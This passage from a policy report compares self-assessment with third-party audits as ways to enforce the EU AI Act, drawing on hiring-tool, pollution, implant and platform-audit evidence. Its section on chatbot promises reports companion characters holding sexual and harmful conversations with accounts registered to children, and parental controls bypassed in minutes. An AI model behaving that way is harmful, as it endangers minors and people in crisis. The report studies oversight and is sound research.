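An auditor can test whether a protection helps users. If a provider plans to stop its AI companion from pleading with users who say goodbye, it can make the change for a randomly chosen half of consenting users a month before the rest. This gives the auditor a fair comparison without giving anyone a riskier product than they already had. For minors, parents should consent and the young people should agree. If early results show a clear benefit, everyone should get the protection at once.

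Existing trials include some useful safeguards. Kirk and colleagues had ethics approval and monitored participants throughout. Akbulut and colleagues ran a pilot with 119 people, noticed that the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional, and changed its instructions before the main trial. After the main trial, they told participants which version of the chatbot they had used and let them have their data deleted. A trial with vulnerable users would also need a clinician on call and a rule, set in advance, for when to stop.

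### A workable audit

None of these methods is enough alone, but an audit could combine them. The design below is a proposal based on the studies above, not an existing scheme.

| Part | What exists | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests before release | Published tests and graders | A duty to pass them |
| A randomised trial of major design changes | Trials by universities, companies and a public institute | A trial before the change reaches everyone |
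| Monitoring after release | Company estimates, classifiers and questionnaires | Thresholds and responses fixed in advance |
| An independent party that holds the data | Joint studies by companies and universities | Control of the data and the right to publish |

The behavioural tests come first because they are quick and put nobody at risk. A companion that encourages self-harm in a simulated conversation should not go on to a trial with real people.

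The trial would cover changes that could plausibly affect attachment, such as a new voice, a longer memory or a warmer personality. A reasonable minimum would be about 1,600 people per group, with extra places for heavy users. The trial should last at least three months, longer than any of the trials above. Three months is a long wait for a software company, which is a good reason to limit the requirement to major changes and large providers.

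For monitoring, the provider might send the dependence questionnaire to a random sample of users every quarter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in high scores from 5% to 6%, it would need about 8,200 answers each time. The plan should specify what happens if the share of high scores crosses 6%. For example, the provider might have to suspend the latest change while the auditor investigates. Without such a rule, the provider can always find a harmless explanation for the rise. The sample should include people who recently quit, since the figures could otherwise improve because unhappy users left.

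No research shows exactly where a threshold should be, so clinicians, users and the auditor would have to agree on one. A provider that set the threshold alone could choose a level it never expected to reach.

The independent party could be a university or a specialised auditor. In the MIT and OpenAI studies, OpenAI supplied the accounts and the logs, and its staff co-wrote the papers. The teams registered the trial's questions in advance, which makes it harder to hide an awkward result, but outsiders still had to rely on OpenAI for the data. Under the proposed arrangement, the provider would run classifiers on its own systems and, with users' consent, send only the resulting labels. The independent party would link the labels to the questionnaires, check the classifiers on a sample of conversations that users had agreed to share, and publish the results whatever they were.

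A provider could still avoid a trial by splitting a major change into small updates. The monitoring should therefore compare each quarter with a fixed starting point as well as the previous quarter, so that a slow rise in dependence eventually crosses the threshold.

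## How well has self-assessment worked where it has been tried?

The best evidence on self-assessment comes from ordinary products, a New York City law on hiring tools, promises by AI companies, and American rules on pollution and workplace safety. It covers three kinds of failure: not publishing information, breaking the rules, and selling a product that hurts someone. Most of the figures concern missing information, because researchers can count it without leaving their desks. Those figures don't show whether products are safe, since a pushchair can be safe even if the seller left its address off a web page, or dangerous despite perfect paperwork.

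### Products that manufacturers declare safe themselves

The AI Act copied internal control from product law, under which manufacturers have declared their own goods compliant for decades. The European Commission evaluated that system in 2022. *Publication of the NLF Evaluation Staff Working Document* (2022), from Eurovent, a trade association for makers of cooling and ventilation equipment, reports that the Commission found the system effective and efficient. The Product Compliance Institute's *Public consultation on updating the New Legislative Framework and EU product rules* (2025) reports that the Commission also considered the CE mark highly valuable.

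That verdict on the system is favourable, but it doesn't show how many self-declared products break the rules, and regulators mostly don't know. *Product safety baseline compliance research*, from Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), describes a general lack of good national data on whether consumer products comply. The office had to commission research just to develop a way of measuring compliance. Inspectors' ordinary results are a poor substitute because inspectors usually test products they already suspect.

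Large coordinated checks often cover only product information. In 2026, EU authorities examined nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products, and 42% lacked required details such as the name of a responsible person in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). A general safety law that also covers goods without a CE mark requires these details. The 42% figure doesn't measure how many products were unsafe.

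The same check found that 91% of online marketplaces had registered with the EU's product safety portal, up from 53% a year earlier. Being checked may well have prompted companies to register, though registering is one of the easiest requirements to meet.

Testing companies are more pessimistic. Intertek (2023), which sells testing and certification, wrote that the EU market was still full of non-compliant self-declared products and that their numbers seemed to be rising. It cited a market study by its trade association, the TIC Council, and the 2,117 alerts about dangerous products that authorities issued in 2022. The alerts are weak evidence for this claim because they include goods that carry no CE mark, such as cosmetics and clothing, and because their number rises when authorities search harder, even if products are no worse.

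In surveys from the 2010s, an industry federation that later became part of the TIC Council reported safety-critical faults in roughly one in six self-declared electrical products, against fewer than one in 100 certified ones. But the federation's members make money from certification, and manufacturers that pay for a certificate are probably more careful anyway. If the self-declared group contained more cheap products from unknown brands, that would also explain some of the gap. A fairer test would draw similar products at random and send them to a laboratory that didn't know which were certified.

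Manufacturers have the opposite interest, since self-declaration saves them money, but they are also unhappy with the inspections that are supposed to back it up. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology manufacturers, concludes in its *Position paper on the European Product Act market surveillance* that EU market surveillance still does not work as it should. It asks for an EU-level authority and minimum criteria that would increase the number of checks. Its members have an interest in this complaint too, because they lose sales to competitors who ignore the rules, but the complaint does not help them argue for self-declaration. The Commission seems to agree at least in part, since its list of the ten worst barriers to the single market includes outdated product rules and poor compliance, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026).

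Self-assessment will probably work less well under the AI Act's internal control procedure than it has for other products. A kettle manufacturer knows which test its kettle has to pass, and an inspector can buy the kettle in a shop and repeat the test. But the provider of a CV-ranking tool has no accuracy standard to follow yet, and an inspector can't judge the tool without the provider's data or a large set of realistic applications.

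### When companies decide whether a law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied example of companies making this decision about AI. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

A third party carries out the audit, but the employer decides whether it needs one. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgement. Two employers can therefore have different duties even if they use identical software. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* that the law does not cover employers as long as human managers play the predominant role in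 decisions.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The study can't determine how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is not covered, or might have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Some employers also send the notice only after a person applies, so the students, who did not apply for jobs, would not have seen it. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the companies that comply but not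 the ones that don't. The sample is also limited because it came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates.

The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. This complies with the law and might protect applicants, depending on how fair the employer's recruiters are.

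There are stronger signs that some employers hide bad results. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit with two low ratios, though it may simply have stopped using the tool.

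Local Law 144 gives employers a reason to withhold bad audit results. It sets no minimum ratio, so a bad result is not itself a breach, but publishing one could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. An employer that posts nothing risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day, but a discrimination case could cost far more.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, but the law doesn't cover all such software, so we can't calculate a compliance rate from these figures either.

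Even the posted audits can mislead, because many applicants don't state their sex or race and auditors leave them out. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who stated their sex | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.80 |
| All applicants | 60 of 120 (50%) | 46 of 130 (35%) | 0.71 |

The audit would report a ratio of 0.80 and flag no problem, although the tool's real ratio is 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often push a tool below the 0.8 line. They could not find out how the missing applicants had fared, so this failure is possible but unproven.

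The city was supposed to catch such problems, but in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement of the law "ineffective", the law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency had found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints to find other cases, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

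This is the best evidence of rule-breaking under Local Law 144, but it understates the problem because it covers only employers that had posted something. The 17 findings are potential violations that no court has confirmed. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to ask for interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. By November 2026 it had more money and staff and a new research division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacted them.

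No study has shown whether Local Law 144 made hiring fairer or less fair. Outsiders don't know which employers use the automated hiring tools it covers, so they can't compare applicants assessed by one with applicants who weren't.

### Would providers do the same under the AI Act?

The AI Act closes part of this gap. A provider that claims the exemption in Article 6(3) must register its system, and a tool that profiles applicants can't be exempt, regardless of how much weight recruiters give its output.

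But a provider can also conclude that its system falls outside Annex III altogether, in which case it registers nothing. Suppose a firm markets its software as a way to "organise" applications, and recruiters use the resulting order as a ranking. If the firm decides that this does not count as evaluating candidates, the product will not appear in the EU database. An outsider would then face the same problem as the Cornell students.

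Honest providers may also find it difficult to decide whether a system is high-risk. In 2023, appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, used drafts of the Act to classify 106 AI systems from companies. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not tell for the remaining 40%. Its own staff did the classifying, so the study shows how unclear the drafts were, not how providers behave. The final text and the Commission's draft guidelines have since settled some of the unclear cases. But if specialists disagree about a borderline system, an authority will struggle to prove that its provider misclassified it on purpose. New York City's own agencies have had similar trouble. Smart Cities Dive reports that a state audit found they still lacked a shared definition of AI and were not clearly reporting which AI tools they used.

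### What AI companies promised the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments and no arrangement for checking whether companies kept them. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

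The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed about a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the parameters someone would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so the 53% average doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. A company that guards its model well but says nothing about it gets zero, and there are good reasons not to publish security details. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

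Some of the scores are also too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, but many earned full scores because they make no models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The wording of the promises, such as one to "advance privacy", made strict scoring nearly impossible. Two people scored each answer independently, and they agreed only 76% of the time before discussing it.

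The AI Act improves on this by letting authorities demand a provider's technical file, so they can check claims such as "we do this but haven't published it." Outside researchers still can't see the file and will have the same difficulty as Wang and colleagues, unless authorities publish what they find.

### Whether openness lasts without a legal duty

Voluntary disclosure can also shrink. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they reveal about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports a lower average of about 41 across 13 companies.

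Part of the fall comes from changes in measurement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed many of its indicators, made several of them stricter, and added companies that had never taken part, including xAI, which scored 14. But some of the fall is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, and in 2025 it no longer did. Meta fell by 29 points and Mistral by 37, while Amazon fell by only 2, and stricter marking alone is unlikely to produce such different results.

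IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, so other companies can't easily argue that they were unable to disclose more. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences in scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, so the score also partly measures how much effort they put into the index itself.

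Companies publish many test results, but none of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that has already seen the questions will score higher than it should. Under internal control, only the provider would check for this overlap, and it may not do so.

### What chatbot companies promised about children and crises

Outsiders can check a companion AI company's promises about its product because anyone can open an account. In October 2024, Character.AI announced a pop-up that would direct users to a suicide helpline when they typed certain phrases, along with changes to make its characters safer for minors. In September 2025, two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, reported 669 harmful interactions, some of them sexual, in 50 hours of conversation between the characters and adults using accounts registered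 to children. That is about one every five minutes. The campaigners picked the characters and judged the replies themselves, so the rate is a poor guide to what an average child would encounter, but the tests do show that the protections for minors were easy to get past. Two months later, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

A company can also do exactly what it promised without solving the problem. A helpline pop-up doesn't change the character's next reply, and Character.AI's characters still responded poorly to simulated suicidal users in the Singaporean tests of mid-2026. OpenAI promised parental controls for ChatGPT in early September 2025 and released them within the month. A Washington Post columnist then got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account.

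Journalists, campaigners and researchers found these cases by looking for failures, and nobody has systematically counted how many promises were kept and how many were broken. The cases also don't show that children were harmed, since a child can evade a control without coming to harm.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Research on pollution comes closer to measuring effects on people, and researchers have had decades to improve their methods. The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Members of the industry's main trade association agreed to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and worker safety. In the early years, each company assessed its own progress, with no outside check and no explicit penalty for doing badly.

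In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the US government's register of toxic releases to compare members' factories with other chemical factories, adjusting for each factory's size, its line of business and how poisonous its emissions were. Members' factories did not improve faster than the others and, if anything, improved more slowly.

The main weakness of this evidence is that companies chose to join. Members tended to be large, well known and more polluting than others in their industry, and such companies might have improved slowly even without the programme. The register also relies on figures that factories report themselves.

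In two later studies, both published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger analysed data from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods meant to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join. In one, they found that membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar factories outside the programme. In the other, they found that it cut accidents by about 69%. These corrections depend on assumptions that no one can fully test, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

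The two results may differ because the failures harm different people. An explosion kills a company's own workers and stops production, so the company has a strong reason to take its own safety code seriously. Steady emissions mostly affect the neighbours. If this explanation is right, self-assessment should work better for some of the AI Act's requirements than for others. Customers will tell the provider of a CV-ranking tool within hours if the software crashes. But if the tool ranks applicants with foreign names too low, the customers may never notice, and the applicants don't know why they were rejected.

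### Companies that report their own violations

Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found better results in a programme run by a regulator. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they compared facilities that had reported themselves with similar ones that had not. The self-reporters later complied better with the law and had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals. The regulator also inspected them less, which seems to have been justified.

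Fewer inspections would by themselves reduce recorded violations, so the drop in accidental releases is the more convincing result. Some doubt remains because the companies that volunteered may already have decided to clean up.

An earlier study by the same two researchers, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), examined when companies follow through on a commitment to police themselves, using American industrial facilities subject to air pollution law from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Those with a poor record, which regulators most need to change, were less likely to. Facilities that committed under an explicit threat of punishment were also less likely to follow through than those that committed without one.

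That last finding doesn't fully apply to the AI Act, where internal control is compulsory rather than voluntary. The Act has no comparable leniency programme for providers that report themselves, although Article 99 requires authorities to consider how far a company cooperated, and whether it reported the infringement itself, when they set a fine. A provider that finds bias in its tool after sale must correct it and, if the tool presents a risk, inform the authorities, but doing so doesn't guarantee better treatment.

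### The case for letting providers check themselves

Providers have information about their systems that outsiders must request. Employers covered by Local Law 144 usually lease their hiring tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the software's inner workings and training data. Under the AI Act, the provider is responsible, and it has access to both for any system it built itself. It can use the data to find out why a tool ranks older applicants lower, for example.

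Self-assessment is also quick. A provider can rerun its tests on the day of an update, whereas most medical device assessors take more than a year to issue a certificate. For software that changes every few weeks, frequent checks by the provider could catch more faults than rare checks by an outside assessor. They could also be cheap, since most of the work is testing that a careful company would do anyway. These benefits depend on the provider wanting to find faults, though independent auditors have conflicts of interest too.

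Inspections can supply some of the motivation to follow the rules. The best experiment on this comes from workplace safety, where employers are responsible for following the rules every day and inspectors visit only occasionally. California's safety regulator chose some of its inspections in high-hazard industries at random, and David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, and the cost of injuries was 26% lower. Because the selection was random, the inspections very probably caused the difference, and the study measured actual injuries rather than the quality of paperwork. AI inspectors would have a harder job, because they can't see a biased ranking the way they can see a missing guard on a saw.

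Fines may be a weaker deterrent than they first appear. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 caps a fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. A new quality management system would cost it at least €193,000, according to the 2021 study for the Commission. On those figures alone, complying would be cheaper only if the firm thought it had at least a 64% chance of receiving the maximum fine. Simplified rules for small firms should lower the cost of complying, and an order to withdraw the product could do far more damage than the fine. But an authority must check a firm's compliance before it can impose either penalty, and in New York the agency that carried out such checks found one problem where the state's auditors found 17.

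## Do third-party audits find more, and what makes them reliable?

An outside auditor has less reason than a provider to overlook a fault, but still has some if it hopes for repeat business. The best experiment on the subject found a very large difference between two ways of organising audits, but it did not compare audits with self-assessment.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an outside firm audit them every year. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, much as an AI provider chooses and pays a notified body.

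An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement. They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

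- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- **Payment:** a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- **Re-checks:** engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses:** in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

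The other factories kept the old system. The colleges also re-checked some of these and found that 29% of audit readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new arrangement cut the share of false readings by 23 percentage points, to about 6%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at factories assigned to it than at factories that hired it, so better auditors don't explain the change.

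About six months after the last audits, the factories under the new arrangement also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of that gap comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The improvement came from factories far above the limit, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour where factories expected the regulator to act on the results.

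Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. They also point out that a flat fee does little if the factory can still pick a lenient auditor, and that random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

The new arrangement did not noticeably reduce the share of factories that skipped the audit. Roughly 30% filed no report in a given year under either system, some because they disputed that the law covered them. New York employers made similar arguments about their hiring tools.

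The evidence convinced the regulator to adopt random assignment in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and the others belong. According to a National Science Foundation grant summary, Gujarat also began paying auditors centrally.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company separate from TÜV SÜD. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004 it also certified the implants' design, which specified a gel from the American supplier NuSil.

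From October 2002, PIP filled many of the implants with a gel it had not declared. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early, so the health ministry advised the women concerned to have the implants removed as a precaution.

TÜV Rheinland defends itself in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) by saying that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished products. It says PIP committed a sophisticated fraud by giving auditors extensive documents about a gel it wasn't always using. The French criminal courts agreed that TÜV Rheinland was a victim of that fraud.

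According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, PIP deleted its purchases of the undeclared gel from its database but never recorded fake purchases of the approved gel. In 2004 it bought no approved gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants. The auditors checked the purchasing department that November and could have exposed the fraud by comparing the gel bought with the implants made, or by asking the supplier how much it had delivered. A surprise visit would also have exposed it, because employees hid the undeclared gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

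The law allowed notified bodies to inspect manufacturers unannounced, but in 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that they had no general duty to do so, or to examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. They had to take the necessary steps only when there was evidence that a device might not comply. This rule has a weakness, because an assessor that never looks at the records is unlikely to find such evidence.

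National courts then disagreed about who should pay. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, rejected the appeal of the patient whose case had led to the EU ruling. In another case, the Bundesgerichtshof (2020) held that patients had no claim of their own under TÜV Rheinland's contract with PIP.

In France, the Aix-en-Provence appeal court found TÜV Rheinland liable (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others whose documents didn't show that they had the certified implant model. TÜV Rheinland reported that the Paris appeal court dismissed many claims, including all those from women who received their implants before September 2006.

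In May 2023, 13 years after inspectors found the gel, the Cour de cassation upheld the Aix court's finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duty of vigilance. But it annulled the order to pay damages, because the Aix court had held the company responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. A court in Lyon then had to reconsider the damages.

One fraud can't show how often notified bodies fail, and a client that lies is the hardest kind to audit. There may also have been few warning signs from outside, since TÜV Rheinland told the court that the implants' reported rupture rate stayed near the average until late 2009. But the auditors had visited the department that held the useful figures. In September 2013, the European Commission issued a recommendation on how notified bodies should carry out audits, including unannounced ones, and Team-NB (2015) published guidance on applying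 it.

### The yearly audits of large platforms

The closest precedent in digital regulation is the yearly audit that very large platforms and search engines must pay for under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Large accountancy firms have done much of the auditing. Nineteen companies published the first round of audit reports at the end of 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

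These auditors reached at least one negative conclusion in every first-round report except Wikipedia's, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. But each report gives separate opinions on many duties, and most were favourable. KPMG (2026), itself an audit firm, found that negative opinions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, which most companies published in late 2025. Fully positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%. A third round was due around the end of 2026.

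Negative opinions may have dropped because platforms fixed problems the first auditors had found, as the law intends, or because platforms learned how to satisfy their auditors. The Gujarat researchers repeated a random sample of checks, but nobody did that for these audits, so we can't tell from the percentages which explanation is right. KPMG found that duties on content moderation received the most negative opinions in the second round.

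The auditors were much less critical of how platforms handle systemic risks, such as harm to minors or to elections. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (DSA Observatory, 2025) reports that only X received any negative opinions on these duties in the first round. Auditors mostly checked that a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and a countermeasure for each risk, but a platform can have both and still underestimate a risk.

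In four cases, the auditor declined to give an opinion because the Commission was already investigating the platform. Auditors have sensible reasons not to pre-empt a regulator, but readers were left without an independent opinion on some of the platforms the Commission was most worried about.

Vague criteria also make audits less reliable. The DSA often requires something to be timely or effective without giving a figure, and the DSA Observatory found that platforms had defined some of the benchmarks themselves. If a platform promises to answer complaints within ten days, for example, its auditor can confirm that it does so without asking whether ten days is soon enough.

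In its detailed rules for the audits, the European Commission calls them an important tool that can inform its supervision. Solarova and Pecher (2026) are less sure, and begin their study of audit reports by observing that little is known about how well the audits ensure compliance. The study covers three duties concerning algorithms, including the limits on profiling minors.

### How much an AI auditor needs to see

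Research on AI audits has concentrated on what auditors can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal calculations and parameters. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built the system, such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

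If an auditor sends a CV-ranking tool thousands of invented applications and finds that it ranks older people lower, that proves the bias. Access to the model and the data would help the auditor learn whether the tool is picking up on graduation dates or on gaps in employment. White-box access also lets an auditor search systematically for inputs that make the system fail. With black-box access, the auditor mostly has to guess those inputs, so a clean result is less reassuring.

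Casper and colleagues are right that outside testing can't rule out much, but it has exposed large failures, for example in the tests of companion apps. An auditor with full access and a reason to please the client could easily find less than a hostile outsider with an ordinary account.

Deborah Raji and colleagues take up that conflict in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), distinguishing auditors who work for the company from outsiders, such as journalists and academics, who choose their own questions but usually lack inside access. After comparing audits in finance, health and environmental regulation, they conclude that audits alone are unlikely to hold AI developers to account. Accountability also depends on the institutions around the audit, which determine who accredits auditors, who guarantees them access and who has to respond to their findings.

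*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) turns such ideas into a proposal for the companies that build the most advanced models. It centres on four AI Assurance Levels, which show how far readers can rely on an audit. At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the best of current practice, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and mostly assesses a particular system. At level 2, the auditor needs more confidential information and also examines the company as a whole. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

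Brundage's institute promotes AI auditing, and several co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. The scale is still useful, because a certificate alone may not show how much an audit checked. The CE mark on a PIP implant, for example, would have looked the same after a much more thorough audit, so surgeons and patients could not tell how little of the production process anyone had verified.

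### How the AI Act's notified bodies compare

The AI Act is strongest on access, since Annex VII lets a notified body see the data and, if necessary, the model. It also goes further than the rule in the PIP case by requiring a notified body that isn't satisfied with the provider's tests to run its own. But in that case, TÜV Rheinland had access to the purchasing records and didn't make the comparison that mattered. Someone assessing an AI system could make the same kind of mistake by reading a description of the training data without checking it against the files on the provider's servers.

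The Act's system is closer to the old one in Gujarat in how auditors are chosen and paid, because most providers that need a notified body will choose and pay their own. The ban on applying to two bodies at once limits shopping around, but a provider can still apply first to the body with the most lenient reputation.

Providers don't choose their assessor when a public authority assesses a police or migration system. They also don't choose it for the few biometric systems under the AI Office, where the Commission appears to choose. The Commission's arrangement would work better with a fixed fee, because an assessor that competes on price has a reason to skimp on testing.

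The lack of a clear criterion may matter most. In Gujarat, the limit for one common measure of water pollution was 30 milligrams of oxygen demand per litre. Re-checks at factories that released their waste water without further treatment found an average of 191. That was clearly over the limit, and the colleges could show that an auditor who reported 29 was wrong. But if a notified body decides that a face-matching system's accuracy is "appropriate", a second assessor can disagree but can't prove that the first was wrong.

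Re-checks could still test the numbers behind the verdict. Suppose a notified body accepts a provider's claim that its stadium software wrongly flags 0.1% of fans. A public laboratory could run the same software on secret footage and find a rate of 0.5%. The law doesn't set a maximum rate, but the laboratory would have shown that the provider's file was misleading and that the notified body had missed it. After a few such results, the body's supervising authority would know how far to trust it.

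The Act doesn't require anyone to repeat a random sample of assessments, though authorities supervise notified bodies and can examine certified systems. Annex VII also doesn't require unannounced visits to providers, which is surprising after the PIP breast implant scandal.

The AI Act requires less to be published than the DSA does. Platforms must publish their DSA audit reports, so researchers could see that auditors were relying on benchmarks the platforms had written. Under the AI Act, the public sees only the notified body's certificate. That may be enough for a buyer who wants to know whether a system passed, but it doesn't let anyone judge the assessor.

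Authorities can fine a notified body, but a person harmed by a certified system would have to sue under national law, as the women with PIP implants did. The threat of thousands of claims probably makes assessors more careful. But lawsuits are a poor way to compensate people, and suing an assessor of AI would be even harder, because a fan wrongly flagged by stadium software may never learn which system did it or who certified it, while a woman with a ruptured implant at least knows that something went wrong.

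### Arrangements between the two procedures

Legislators have options besides internal control and assessment by a notified body. The table compares four, most of which could be combined with either.

| Arrangement | What gets checked | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inspection of self-assessed systems | A sample chosen by chance | Providers can't choose the inspector | Most systems go unexamined |
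| Auditors assigned by the regulator | Every system of a given kind | Auditors gain nothing from leniency | It needs several competent auditors |
| Protected access for researchers | Whatever researchers choose | No commercial tie to the provider | Coverage is patchy |
| Voluntary certification | Systems whose providers volunteer | It can start without a new law | The worst providers stay away |

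There is good evidence that random inspections reduced injuries in California workplaces. In Gujarat, however, the regulator had to inspect and threaten many extra factories to get a few to clean up, according to a separate study by the same team described in the National Science Foundation summary. Inspections are likely to be worthwhile only if they are cheap or uncover serious violations.

Random inspections would also help the Commission decide whether to extend the AI Act's notified-body procedure to hiring or credit software. It must first consider how well internal control has worked, which complaints alone can't show. If authorities inspected 100 randomly chosen hiring tools and found 20 in breach, the share of all hiring tools in breach would probably be between 12% and 28%. That range is wide, but it would be far better evidence than is available for most products that manufacturers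 declare safe themselves.

Random inspection would also provide some deterrence. If authorities inspected 5% of providers a year, each provider would have about a 19% chance of being inspected over four years, the longest a notified body's certificate for the same system could last without renewal. Market surveillance authorities can already demand a provider's file, so they could begin random inspections without new legislation.

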